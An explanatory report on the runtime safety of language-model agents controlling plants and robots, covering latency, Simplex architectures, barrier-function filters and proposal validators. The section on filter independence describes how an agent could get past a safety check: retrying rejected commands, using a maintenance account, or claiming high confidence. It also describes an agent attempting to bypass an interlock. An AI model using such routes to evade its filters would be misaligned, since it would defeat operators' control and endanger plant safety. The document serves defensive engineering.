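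Average response time is a poor guide to whether a system will meet a deadline. Suppose a model call normally takes 2 seconds, but one in 100 takes 30 seconds because the provider's servers are busy. The average is only 2.3 seconds. But if a decision needs eight calls in a row, nearly 8% of decisions will include at least one 30-second call.

Slow responses are partly due to how people build AI systems. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software and chips for neural networks are designed to be fast on average rather than to have a reliable worst-case response time. Response times therefore vary widely, especially when several networks share a chip, and this variation can make a control loop unstable.

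Ruling out rare delays takes many runs. Vyas and colleagues report average times for the 60 runs that GPT-4.1-mini completed on the mixing tanks. Even if all 60 had met some deadline, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Slow calls may also cluster at the worst moment, for example when a storm disturbs many sites and all their agents call the same provider.

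Engineers can limit the delay of each model call with a timeout, for example by abandoning the call after 10 seconds. When a call times out, the agent has no answer, and something else has to control the process.

### A time budget for a reactor

Consider a reactor that is 10 K below its temperature limit and warming by 2 K a minute. It will reach the limit in 5 minutes, or 300 seconds. Detection takes 60 seconds, and any corrective action needs another 60 seconds to work, which leaves 180 seconds for decisions. If the agent takes 45 seconds to make a proposal and have it checked, three rounds fit:

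60 + 3 × 45 + 60 = 255 seconds.

A fourth round would use all 300 seconds, so the agent should stop after a third rejection to leave time for the fallback. If the fallback is emergency cooling that also takes 60 seconds to work, it has to start by second 240, which is when the fourth round would end. Three rounds leave a margin of 45 seconds, which a single model call would use up if it took 45 seconds longer than usual.

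The reactor may warm faster than a steady 2 K a minute, because many reactions release heat and run faster as they get hotter. If every extra kelvin makes this reactor warm 10% faster, it reaches the limit in about 193 seconds instead of 300, which leaves time for only one round.

Faster checks allow more rounds in the same amount of time. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) note that checking a proposal against a plant's written rules takes almost no time, whereas even a short simulation takes up most of a round. They recommend stopping when the agent keeps making the same type of mistake, rather than after a fixed number of proposals. This saves time when the agent is stuck, but a reactor that can tolerate 180 seconds of delay still needs a time limit.

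### How late corrections make things worse

A loop that makes corrections continuously can fail even if no single correction misses a deadline. Let x be the difference between a boiler's water level and its target. Suppose the controller changes the level at a rate proportional to the error it measured τ seconds earlier:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

The gain k sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. With k = 0.1 per second, the controller corrects an error of 4 centimetres at 0.4 centimetres per second. Without a delay, the error would shrink smoothly at any gain.

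Now suppose the measurements are 10 seconds old and the level has been 4 centimetres too low for some time. With k = 0.1, the level reaches its target after 10 seconds, but the controller keeps adding water because its measurements still show a low level. The level rises to 2 centimetres above the target, and the later swings get smaller. With k = 0.2, the level overshoots by 6 centimetres, then drops to about 8 centimetres below the target, and the swings keep growing.

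At some gain in between, the swings neither grow nor shrink. To find it, try a steady oscillation, x = cos(ωt). Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), while the delayed correction is −k cos(ωt − ωτ). As the gain rises from zero, these first match when ωτ = π/2 and k = ω, because cos(ωt − π/2) = sin(ωt). Together, the two conditions give kτ = π/2, so the loop is stable only if

kτ < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

With a 10-second delay, the gain must therefore be below about 0.157 per second. At this limit, a full oscillation takes 40 seconds, so each correction comes a quarter of an oscillation late. The correction is strongest just as the level passes its target, which makes the level overshoot.

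A sensible design stays well below the stability limit. For the level to return from a steady error without overshooting, kτ can be at most 1/e, or about 0.37, which means a gain of at most 0.037 per second. The limit is lower for an agent that makes corrections in steps. If it takes a measurement every 10 seconds, needs 10 seconds to answer and holds each correction until the next one, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 0.1 per second instead of 0.157. This is because the measurement behind each correction is 20 seconds old by the time the correction ends.

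Longer delays thus require weaker corrections. With a total delay of 45 seconds, the limit for continuous correction drops to 0.035 per second. The loop can still be stable, but a disturbance will push the level further before the controller brings it back.

If the delay is too long, a proportional controller can't stabilise some processes at any gain. In a runaway reaction, for example, the temperature error grows by itself at a rate proportional to its size. If the growth rate is a and the delay is τ, a proportional controller can stabilise the process only if aτ is less than 1. An error that doubles every 10 seconds has a growth rate of 0.069 per second, so no gain will stabilise it once the delay exceeds about 14 seconds. An agent that takes 45 seconds to respond should not be the only control on such a reaction.

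### A language model as an unreliable network

Control engineers already have methods for loops that run over unreliable networks, where data arrive late, go missing or lose precision. Du and Chan argue that the same methods can describe a language model in a control loop.

| Problem with the language model | Equivalent in a network | Example in a boiler house |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce an answer | Delay | The new pressure target is based on readings from 20 seconds ago |
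| Timeout or failed call | Lost packet | The old target stays in force |
| Output made of tokens (units of text) | Quantisation, or rounding to fixed steps | The agent can choose 10 or 10.5 bar, but nothing in between |
| Plausible but false output | Bounded disturbance | The agent asks for 14 bar when 10 is right |

They add these problems to their model of an agent in the supervisor's role, which has two timescales: milliseconds for the inner loop, and seconds or minutes for the language model's choice of settings. Du and Chan write that choice as

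θ = θ* + δ,

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. They then assume that large errors are rare, so that the probability of an error greater than ε is at most some known value β(ε). They also assume that a small error in the settings causes only a small error in the command.

Finally, the inner loop has to be input-to-state stable, which means that a bounded disturbance can push the process only a bounded distance from its target:

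|x(t)| ≤ φ(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far).

The first term is the effect of the starting error, which fades with time. The second is the most error the disturbance can cause, which depends on the disturbance's size. For example, suppose a boiler's controller removes the pressure error at 10% per second while a disturbance adds at most 0.05 bar per second. The disturbance can then hold the pressure up to 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5 bar from its target.

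If all these conditions hold, the process should stay within a range around its target. The range widens if the model makes larger errors or more time passes between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because designers still have to show the assumptions are true for their own controller, model and schedule of calls.

The assumption about errors is the hardest to satisfy. Du and Chan acknowledge that a language model can be confident and wrong, so nobody can read its error rate from the probabilities it assigns to its own output. They consider finding a reliable bound on these errors the most important open theoretical problem in the field.

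Engineers can limit the size of an agent's errors from outside the model. If the software accepts only pressure targets between 9 and 11 bar, the error can't exceed 2 bar, whatever the model outputs. This works for numbers, but many of an agent's decisions are choices between separate options, such as which pump to start, and a numerical range can't limit how wrong those are. Du and Chan note that researchers have hardly analysed what happens to stability when a language model switches a system between operating modes.

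The bound on errors also holds only with some probability, and agents make many decisions. If 1% of answers exceed the assumed error and the agent sets a new target every minute, the assumption fails about 14 times a day. Even a stable loop can be unsafe. If the boiler's safety valve opens 0.3 bar above the target, a guarantee that the pressure stays within 0.5 bar of the target doesn't ensure that the valve stays closed.

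The comparison with networks is most useful for delays and lost calls, because engineers can measure both and limit their effects. It is less useful for false answers, which may depend on the situation in ways that ordinary noise does not, or on an attacker who can manipulate the model's input.

### Models that command robots directly

Many robotics researchers put the model inside the fast loop anyway. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and directly produces the robot's movements. This is attractive because nobody has to program a separate controller for every object and task. Du and Chan say that keeping the language model in a slow supervisory role reflects what people can currently prove, rather than a permanent barrier.

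The objection that these models are too slow has also weakened. According to RoboECC, VLA models without special optimisation produce only 3 to 5 updates per second. But Jiang and colleagues cite measurements of an optimised version of π0, a widely used robot model with about 2.7 billion parameters, running on a consumer graphics card. Each update took 20 milliseconds with one camera and 37 with three, which is fast enough for about 50 and 27 updates per second. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 milliseconds for a different model on the same type of card.

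Most VLA models also use action chunking, predicting a sequence of future actions in a single pass. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that this spreads the computation of each pass over many actions and reduces the build-up of errors. The original π0 predicts 50 actions at a time, which would be enough for 2.5 seconds of movement on a robot that carries out 20 actions a second.

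The drawback is that the robot acts on old information, so even one that moves 20 times a second may react to surprises much more slowly. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) gives the example of a robot that carries out eight actions in 400 milliseconds and then stands still for 150 milliseconds while the model calculates the next ones. If someone reaches into the robot's path just after it has taken an image, the robot finishes its 550-millisecond cycle before it takes another, and then needs 150 milliseconds to respond. In those 700 milliseconds, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 70 centimetres.

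The robot can avoid the pauses by calculating the next chunk while it carries out the current one. In this example, the longest reaction time only falls to 550 milliseconds if the robot still completes eight actions from each chunk. *FASTER* (2026) criticises earlier work on real-time robot models for focusing on smooth movement and often overlooking reaction time. Overlapping calculation and movement also means that the robot has moved by the time the new chunk is ready. *FutureRTC* (2026) tries to solve this by predicting the situation in which the robot will start the new actions. But a prediction based on the robot's own planned movements can't include a person who has just walked in.

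Longer chunks mean fewer pauses, but *When to Switch* (2026) notes that the later actions in a long chunk become unreliable without new observations. Jiang and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a robot that carries out more actions before the next calculation moves more smoothly but reacts more slowly.

Other designs split the model itself into a slow and a fast part, like the two timescales in Du and Chan's model. In *Acting While Understanding*, one module updates its interpretation of the scene 3 to 5 times a second, while another plans new actions at every control step. *Leap-VLA* (2026) pairs a slow model for vision and language with a fast one for actions, so that written reasoning doesn't delay the robot's movements. The fast part can react to the robot's latest position, but its understanding of the scene may be a quarter of a second old.

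Speed alone gives no guarantee, though. Du and Chan list three requirements for moving a language model closer to the inner loop without losing formal guarantees: it must run in real time, it must have a verified policy or a fast safety filter around it, and its errors must have an established bound. Faster response times address only the first. For example, in simulated tasks with added delays, the method in *Same Path, Less Time* roughly doubled the rate at which a small model called SmolVLA completed tasks, compared with the best practical alternative. One component raised the model's success rate from 53% to 80.5%, which still leaves about one failure in five attempts.

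Faster control also leaves less time for checks. At 100 updates per second, a safety filter has to approve or change each command in less than 10 milliseconds. Leap-VLA includes a component that can block an action when the instruction doesn't match the scene, but this component is part of the same learned system, so it isn't an independent layer of protection.

### Cloud or local models

A company can run a model in a distant data centre, on a server near the equipment or on the machine itself. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues argue that the process should determine the choice. When a decision can take tens of seconds, a cloud model is fast enough, and cloud services offer the most capable models. Tightly controlled processes need a model on site or answers prepared in advance. Using a cloud model also gives another company information about the plant and makes fault recovery depend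 on an outside service.

Network delay matters much more for robots than for slow processes. An extra 100 milliseconds is about 0.2% of a 45-second round in the reactor example, but it is the entire time between updates for a robot that needs ten a second. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a two-armed robot whose model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds on a cloud server. That leaves only 20 to 30 milliseconds for sending images and returning commands, so the survey recommends bypassing the standard robot software to save 5 to 15 milliseconds.

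Jiang and colleagues estimate the time for a network transfer as the network's basic delay plus the amount of data divided by the transmission rate. Three uncompressed camera images of the size π0 uses contain about 3.6 million bits. Excluding the basic delay, sending them takes less than 4 milliseconds over a one-gigabit-per-second wired connection but 72 milliseconds at 50 megabits per second. Compression reduces the amount of data but takes some time.

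Running the model on the robot avoids network delay but isn't always faster, because a robot has limited space and power for a chip. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compares a computer on the robot with nearby servers connected by Wi-Fi. A powerful server reduced total latency, including network time, by up to about two thirds. The paper also cites evidence that running the model on board can shorten a robot's battery life by up to about 45%.

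For a factory robot, a nearby server may therefore be the best place for the main model, if the robot can stop or move safely without it. But a wireless link can at times be much slower than its typical speed, such as when many robots transmit at once. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) proposes a benchmark for the complete path from camera image to action on local hardware. According to the paper, nobody had measured this path systematically for current models.

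## How can an unsafe command be stopped before it reaches the equipment?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will always give safe commands, but engineers can put a simpler component between the model and the equipment to check each command before it takes effect. This component can hand control to a trusted controller when a command is dangerous, or change the command just enough to make it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains both methods in a tutorial for engineers. Neither method depends on how the agent works, so the same component can check commands from a neural network, a language model or a human pilot.

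### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to try out new controllers on equipment where a failure would be dangerous. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler, verified controller, and a switch between them.

Suppose an AI agent controls the inlet valve of a water tank, and the level must not exceed 5 metres. The backup controller can do only one thing, which is to close the valve. At every check, the switch goes through these steps:

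1. Measure the level and the inflow, and read the agent's command.
2. Use a model of the tank to predict the level and inflow at the next check if the command goes through.
3. Work out whether the backup could still prevent an overflow from there.
4. If it could, pass the command on. If not, let the backup close the valve.

The switch has to act early because the backup needs time to work. At full flow, the level rises by 0.3 metres a minute, and the valve takes two minutes to close. If the inflow falls steadily while the valve closes, the level rises by another 0.3 metres, so the valve has to start closing by 4.7 metres to keep the level from passing 5 metres. The level can also rise by 0.3 metres between the one-minute checks, so the backup has to take over at 4.4 metres.

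The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the equipment within its limits from then on. A tank at 4.9 metres with its valve fully open is still within the limit, but it is outside the recoverable region because an overflow is inevitable. With the valve half open, closing it takes one minute and adds only 7.5 centimetres, so the tank is recoverable up to 4.925 metres. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time.

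If the tank starts in the recoverable region, the switch guarantees that it stays there, because at each check either the agent's command or the backup keeps it there. This holds whatever commands the agent sends.

Sensors also limit the recoverable region. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (De Niz, 2022) describes a vehicle with a lidar (a laser scanner) that detects obstacles 20 metres away and a sonar that detects them at 5 metres. The vehicle can slow by 10 metres per second each second, so stopping from a speed of v takes v²/20 metres. It can therefore travel safely at up to 20 metres per second with the lidar but only 10 with the sonar. If the lidar fails at 20 metres per second, the safety software brakes at once and applies the sonar's limit after the speed has dropped below 10. By then the vehicle has travelled 15 of the 20 metres that the lidar last showed to be clear, and it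 needs the other 5 to stop. These figures assume no reaction time, so a real vehicle would have to go slower.

The region is hard to calculate for complicated equipment, so engineers usually settle for a smaller one that they can prove is recoverable. As a result, the switch takes control from the agent more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by using several verified controllers and constructing the region during operation to suit the conditions. The paper reports that the system stayed safe when faults were deliberately introduced.

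A system can also simulate the backup's recovery at every check instead of calculating the whole region in advance. Auto GCAS, a system of this kind on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, takes over when the predicted recovery path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. However, a simulated recovery becomes less accurate the longer it lasts.

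The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. If it does so as soon as the tank is recoverable, the agent and the backup may alternate rapidly and wear out the valve. Many systems therefore wait for a comfortable margin. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

### Limiting a command with a barrier function

A Simplex switch gives the agent either full control or none. A filter based on a control barrier function can instead reduce a command. The barrier function, h, measures how far the system is from the edge of its safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. The condition is that the closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it:

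dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive coefficient. If this always holds, h can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. The filter passes any command that meets the condition. Otherwise, it chooses the permitted command closest to what the agent asked for.

For the tank, h is the headroom, 5 metres minus the level. Suppose the tank now has a fast valve, so that the inflow changes almost at once. The condition becomes

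rate of rise ≤ α × (5 − level).

With α = 0.2 per minute and a level of 4.5 metres, the permitted rise is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 metres a minute. If the agent commands a rise of 0.3, the filter reduces it to 0.1.

This assumes that the filter has the exact level and that the valve responds immediately. If the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the level could be 4.7, and the permitted rise drops to 0.06. If the command also takes a minute to arrive, and an earlier command is raising the level by 0.1 metres a minute, the level could be 4.8 by then, and the permitted rise drops to 0.04. Rain that adds up to 0.03 metres a minute raises the level further during the delay and also uses up part of the permitted rise.

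| What the filter allows for | Highest possible level | Headroom | Permitted command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading, no delay | 4.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.1 m/min |
| Sensor error of up to 0.2 m | 4.7 m | 0.3 m | 0.06 m/min |
| The same, with a one-minute delay | 4.8 m | 0.2 m | 0.04 m/min |
| The same, with rain of up to 0.03 m/min | 4.83 m | 0.17 m | 0.004 m/min |

In the last row, the tank is safe but the agent can hardly fill it. Better sensors and faster valves therefore let the agent do more and also make the system safer.

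A delay also means that the filter can't change commands that are already on their way. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) therefore has to assume that any commands in transit when the filter starts are safe. The filter also has to predict the state in which a new command will take effect. If the prediction is too far off, the system is guaranteed only to stay within a larger region around the safe one.

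Real filters check at intervals, so they use a version of the condition for separate steps. In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025), h must keep at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(now), with λ between 0 and 1.

With one-minute steps and λ = 0.2, the headroom can shrink from 0.5 metres to 0.4, then 0.32, without ever reaching zero. But if the filter checked only every ten minutes and held the rise at 0.1 metres a minute between checks, the level would reach 5.5 metres by the next check. At α = 0.2 per minute, the checks must be less than five minutes apart.

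A larger α gives the agent more freedom. With α at 0.2 per minute, the filter starts to reduce a request for 0.3 when the level reaches 3.5 metres. With α at 2 per minute, it doesn't interfere until the level reaches 4.85 metres. But it has to check at least every 30 seconds, and small errors in the sensor or valve matter much more.

The hardest part is finding a suitable h. Headroom alone doesn't work for the slow valve in the Simplex example, because the level keeps rising for two minutes whatever the filter does. Similarly, distance to a wall alone doesn't work for a car, because the car keeps moving while it brakes. For a car at distance d from the wall and speed v, with maximum braking a, a suitable function is h = 2ad − v², which is positive as long as the car can still stop in time. In general, h has to describe a region in which some available command always meets the condition.

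Sources disagree about which method is smoother in practice. Hobbs and colleagues associate rapid switching with Simplex and describe barrier filters as smooth, while Jäger and colleagues say that safety filters introduce such chattering. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes the ideal mathematics, so a filter that runs in discrete steps on real equipment may well be less smooth.

### Monitors, reachability and interlocks

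Some safety rules concern order and timing rather than limits on a quantity such as the water level. An example is "After the pump starts, the outlet must open within 30 seconds." Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, and a monitor can check events against them as they happen. A monitor alone only detects violations. If the outlet is still closed after 30 seconds, the monitor can raise an alarm, but the pump has already been running against a closed outlet. A shield blocks actions that would lead to a violation, but it needs a model of what each action can cause. Bensalem and colleagues point out that agents built on language models work in environments that usually lack such a model.

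Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could reach within a given time. Suppose the tank's sensor reads 4.5 metres with an error of up to 0.2 metres, the agent asks to raise the level by 0.3 metres over the next minute, and rain could raise it by as much as 0.03 metres more. After that minute, the level could be anywhere from 4.6 to 5.03 metres. Because this range includes levels above the limit, the filter rejects the command, even though an overflow is unlikely.

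This calculation is easy for one tank but can take far more computation for larger systems. If a program divides each variable into 100 values, four variables give 100 million combinations and five give 10 billion. Nesti and colleagues warn that reachability analysis may need more memory and processing power than a real-time controller has. Hobbs and colleagues describe faster methods that calculate a simple box around the reachable states. For some systems, a single simulation with twice as many variables is enough to calculate the box. The box also contains states the system can't reach, so the filter will reject some safe commands.

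A hard-wired interlock is much simpler and needs no software. A float switch in the tank could cut power to a spring-loaded inlet valve when the water gets too high. The switch has to sit low enough for the valve to close in time, which means 4.7 metres for the slow valve.

| Method | Information it needs | What it establishes | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter | Current state, model, actuator limits, suitable h | The system stays in its safe region if the assumptions hold | Low for each command, but finding h can be hard |
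| Temporal-logic monitor | Events, measurements and a formal rule | Whether the system has broken the rule so far | Usually low |
| Reachability analysis | Possible current states, model, limits on disturbances | The system can't reach an unsafe state within the period | High, and rises steeply with the number of variables |
| Hard-wired interlock | One physical condition | A fixed action follows the condition if the parts work | None |

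These methods work well together. On the tank, a barrier filter can make small corrections during normal operation, and the float switch remains available if the filter's software, model or sensor fails.

### Why the filter must be independent of the agent

An agent that can influence its own filter may be able to get round it. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that this can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a statistical check wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous commands. If an agent proposes ten dangerous commands in turn, and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

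1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If a safety check misses 5% of unsafe commands and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe command gets through is about 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. If the errors are related, the risk over ten attempts can be as low as 5%, when the check misses either all ten commands or none, or as high as 50%, when it never misses more than one. This matters for language-model agents because many automatically try again after a rejection.

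Wan and colleagues solve this by calculating the complete set of permitted commands from the measurements, without relying on the agent's proposal. The tank filter already does this. At 4.5 metres, it permits any rise up to 0.1 metres a minute and rejects a request for 0.3, however often the agent repeats it. If the filter makes this calculation by fixed rules, the only remaining statistical risk during operation is that the measurements don't match the tank's actual state.

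Every command the agent sends to the actuator must pass through a filter that can block it. A filter on the normal control channel won't stop the agent from opening a valve through a maintenance account. The filter also must not skip a check because the agent reports high confidence, since a faulty agent could report high confidence in an unsafe command.

Wan and colleagues prove that, if these conditions hold, the same upper limit on risk applies to every agent, even one designed to cause harm. The owner could then replace the language model without repeating the safety argument. The paper is a draft and purely theoretical, and its proof covers only one filter, not several on different channels.

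The filter's software needs protection too. De Niz proposes running it under a small, verified program called a hypervisor, which keeps it separate from the untrusted software on the same computer. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't change the filter's memory or use up its computing time.

A second copy of the filter would contain the same programming errors as the first. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a multi-agent system for engineering and operations, cites experience from nuclear plants, where such shared faults are the main concern for digital controls. The established defence there is to use different designs. For the tank, a float switch is a better second layer because it doesn't use the filter's software or sensor.

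### How safe steps can lead to a dead end

A filter that checks only whether each command breaks a limit can let an agent reach a state it cannot safely recover from. Suppose a tank's emergency drain leads to a second tank, and each tank has its own filter with a limit of 5 metres. The agent fills both tanks to 4.9 metres, which both filters allow. If rain then raises the level in the first tank, the second has almost no room for the excess water.

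The solution is to check that a safe recovery will still be possible after each command, a property Hobbs and colleagues call viability. The check must include everything the recovery depends on. A filter for both tanks would need to track the second tank's level to keep enough space free. Calculating viability exactly becomes harder with every tank, pump and pipe, so designers often allow only a few recovery actions that they have verified in advance, and the F-16 has only one.

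A command can cause no immediate accident but still leave a machine unable to finish its task. For example, a delivery robot might avoid every obstacle but run out of battery on a level crossing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most filters for vehicles check for collisions and whether the car will stay on the road. It proposes also checking whether the vehicle will still be able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget after a command.

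Filters at several levels of control can help stop unsafe commands. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone in which one filter keeps the aircraft stable, another checks route-following commands, a third checks waypoints, and a fourth checks the mission planner's task assignments. Du and Chan recommend that a language model's changes to targets, limits and modes pass through safety filters before they take effect. Otherwise, a filter at a valve, for example, would have to deal with the consequences of a bad plan when few options are left.

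### Does a filter make any agent safe?

Hobbs and colleagues write that a properly assured safety filter guarantees the safety of the whole system for all time, whatever controller it supervises. This is true only under conditions that the equipment may not meet. Where those conditions are met, a filter would solve much of the problem with language models, because nobody would have to understand the model.

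The filter needs to be able to tell safe states from dangerous ones. Suppose a level sensor gives the same reading whether the water is at 4.5 or 4.95 metres, so that adding 0.1 metres is safe in one case but causes an overflow in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that for any filter

a + b + δ ≥ 1,

where a is the chance of wrongly allowing the command in the dangerous case, b is the chance of wrongly refusing it in the safe case, and δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two. Here δ is zero. If the filter allows at most 1% of the dangerous commands, it must also refuse at least 99% of the safe ones. A better algorithm can't change this. The plant can install another sensor, use only commands that are safe at both levels, or switch to the backup.

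Even good sensors leave some uncertainty, which accumulates across measurements. If a filter uses 13 independent measurements, each with a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, all 13 ranges are correct only about 51% of the time. The filter therefore needs wider ranges, which leave the agent less freedom.

The filter's model also has to be accurate. As with the boiler proof, the guarantee no longer applies if a storm brings more rain than engineers assumed. More cautious assumptions reduce that risk but leave the agent less freedom.

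Even with a perfect model, the filter can't keep the tank safe if the actuator is too weak. At a level of 4.5 metres, the barrier condition lets the water rise by at most 0.1 metres a minute. If a storm adds 0.15 metres a minute, closing the inlet isn't enough, and the tank needs a drain that can remove at least 0.05 metres a minute. Engineers have to check that the actuators are strong enough in every state in the safe region before they rely on the filter.

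Finally, the filter enforces only the limits someone has written down. The tank filter prevents an overflow, but it would let an agent drain the tank until a pump ran dry. The filter's own actions can also be dangerous. The designers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, and barred the system from taking over during landing or aerial refuelling. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

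Limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, a filter that prioritises avoiding the ground may fly it into the forbidden area. A combined filter might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop and is harder to verify.

The same tutorial says that a filter is meant to increase confidence in safety, not to remove the need for a trustworthy main controller. A bad agent behind a good filter will constantly trigger the backup, so the equipment does little useful work and depends heavily on its protective systems. A check can also resemble Simplex without carrying a guarantee. *ADMITBench* (2026), which uses an independent evaluator to judge industrial advice from language models, states that it doesn't inherit the guarantees of a verified architecture. A filter can make any agent respect particular physical limits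 under stated conditions, which is valuable but doesn't make the agent itself safe.

### Results on real equipment

Nesti and colleagues tested the Simplex architecture on two real machines. In both, a hypervisor divided one computer into an untrusted part for a neural network and a protected part for the monitor and backup.

The first machine was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. A small neural network balanced it, with a simple linear controller as backup. The researchers approximated the recoverable region as an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx is less than 1. They chose the matrix P to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The backup took over when xᵀPx reached 1 and returned control once it fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup recovered it.

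Calculating xᵀPx took less than 0.4 microseconds. A full control cycle, including the neural network and communication, took up to 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. None of the 10,000 measured cycles missed the deadline, but they cover only 40 seconds of operation. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one miss every 13 seconds. A miss isn't necessarily dangerous, because the monitor also checks whether the network has sent a new command.

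The proof requires the monitor to predict the state the pendulum would reach after the next command. In the experiment, the monitor checked only the current state, so a single bad command could in principle have taken the pendulum beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this. They skipped the prediction because time was short and the ellipsoid was conservative, and they never saw such a failure. They also tested the ellipsoid by varying the simulated pendulum's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable states on the ellipsoid's boundary. These results are good evidence that the design works, but they don't prove it.

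The second machine was a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. The monitor used a lidar to define three zones around the rover, with speed limits of 1.5 and 1 metres per second in the outer two and a full stop in the innermost. After a stop, a person had to approve the restart. The rover stopped before hitting a wall when the researchers drove it forward at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

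The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved more and came closer to the walls, but the zones slowed it down, and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision or an emergency stop.

The rover's protection depended partly on its neural network. The corridor was about 2 metres wide, so the researchers made the side zones small to avoid constant false stops. They justified this partly because the network normally can't command a speed above 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The network and the monitor also used the same lidar, so a lidar fault could hide an obstacle from both.

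## How well do checks on an agent's proposals work in a process plant?

A safety filter can limit a numerical value, but after a fault in a process plant an agent usually has to choose between options, such as starting a spare pump or cutting the feed. Researchers have therefore paired language-model agents with a validator, a component outside the agent that accepts or rejects each proposed action before the plant carries it out. In tests on simulated plants, validators greatly improved the results of some weak agents but often made little difference to stronger ones.

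### Propose, check, retry, fall back

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues describe fault recovery as a loop. Slightly simplified, one round is

p = Φ(x, f, K, h)

a ~ π(p)

z = V(x, a, K, M).

Here x is the state of the plant, f the detected fault, K the stored knowledge about the plant (what connects to what, which limits apply) and h the list of reasons for earlier rejections. Software combines these into a prompt, p. The language model, π, generates a proposal, a, which can vary between runs even when the prompt is the same. The validator, V, then accepts or rejects the proposal, usually with a plant model, M.

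Suppose the reflux pump on a distillation column stops. The agent asks for more flow from it, and the validator rejects the request because the pump isn't running. The software adds the reason to h, and the agent then proposes starting the spare pump, which the validator accepts. According to the tutorial, an agent corrects itself much faster if the rejection includes the limit, the actuator and the size of the violation.

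If the agent uses up its attempts, a simpler fallback control or procedure takes over. This can be an engineered recovery routine, or it can be no new command, which leaves the fault to the ordinary controllers and interlocks. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) had already used validation and renewed prompts to correct invalid steps in an agent's plans.

### Three ways to check a proposal

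A rule-based validator compares the agent's proposal with a written description of the plant. It checks whether the named pump exists, whether the agent may start it and whether the operating procedure allows this now. It catches every violation that someone has written a rule for, but it can't predict how the plant will respond. For example, a request to cool a reactor to 60°C may break no rule even though the cooling valve is already fully open and the reactor will never reach that temperature.

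A simulation would catch this. It uses a digital twin, a computer model of a particular physical system that is updated with measurements from that system. The validator copies the plant's current state into the twin and simulates the effects of the action over the next half hour or so. Someone has to build the twin, and it can only test an action against faults its builders have modelled.

The third option is to ask a second language model to judge the proposal. The judge needs no rule book or simulator. This is attractive because collecting a plant's diagrams, interlock lists and fault catalogues is usually the largest cost of deployment, according to the tutorial. But the judge only reads a description of the plant and doesn't calculate anything. If the judge and the agent are the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

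ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) is a rule-based scheme with an optional simulation at the end. The agent must submit a structured record with each proposal, and the record must pass a series of gates. The examples below show the kind of proposal each gate is meant to stop.

| Gate | What it checks | Example of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and valid | The agent tries to bypass an interlock |
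| T1 | Trusted measurements support the action | The agent requests emergency cooling without evidence of overheating |
| T2 | The record addresses the relevant hazard | The agent wants to close a vent and doesn't mention pressure |
| T3 | The agent has the authority, and the procedure allows the action | The agent changes a set point without first verifying the sensor |
| T4 (optional) | A simulation shows no unacceptable consequences | The pressure would cross a protective limit within 30 minutes |

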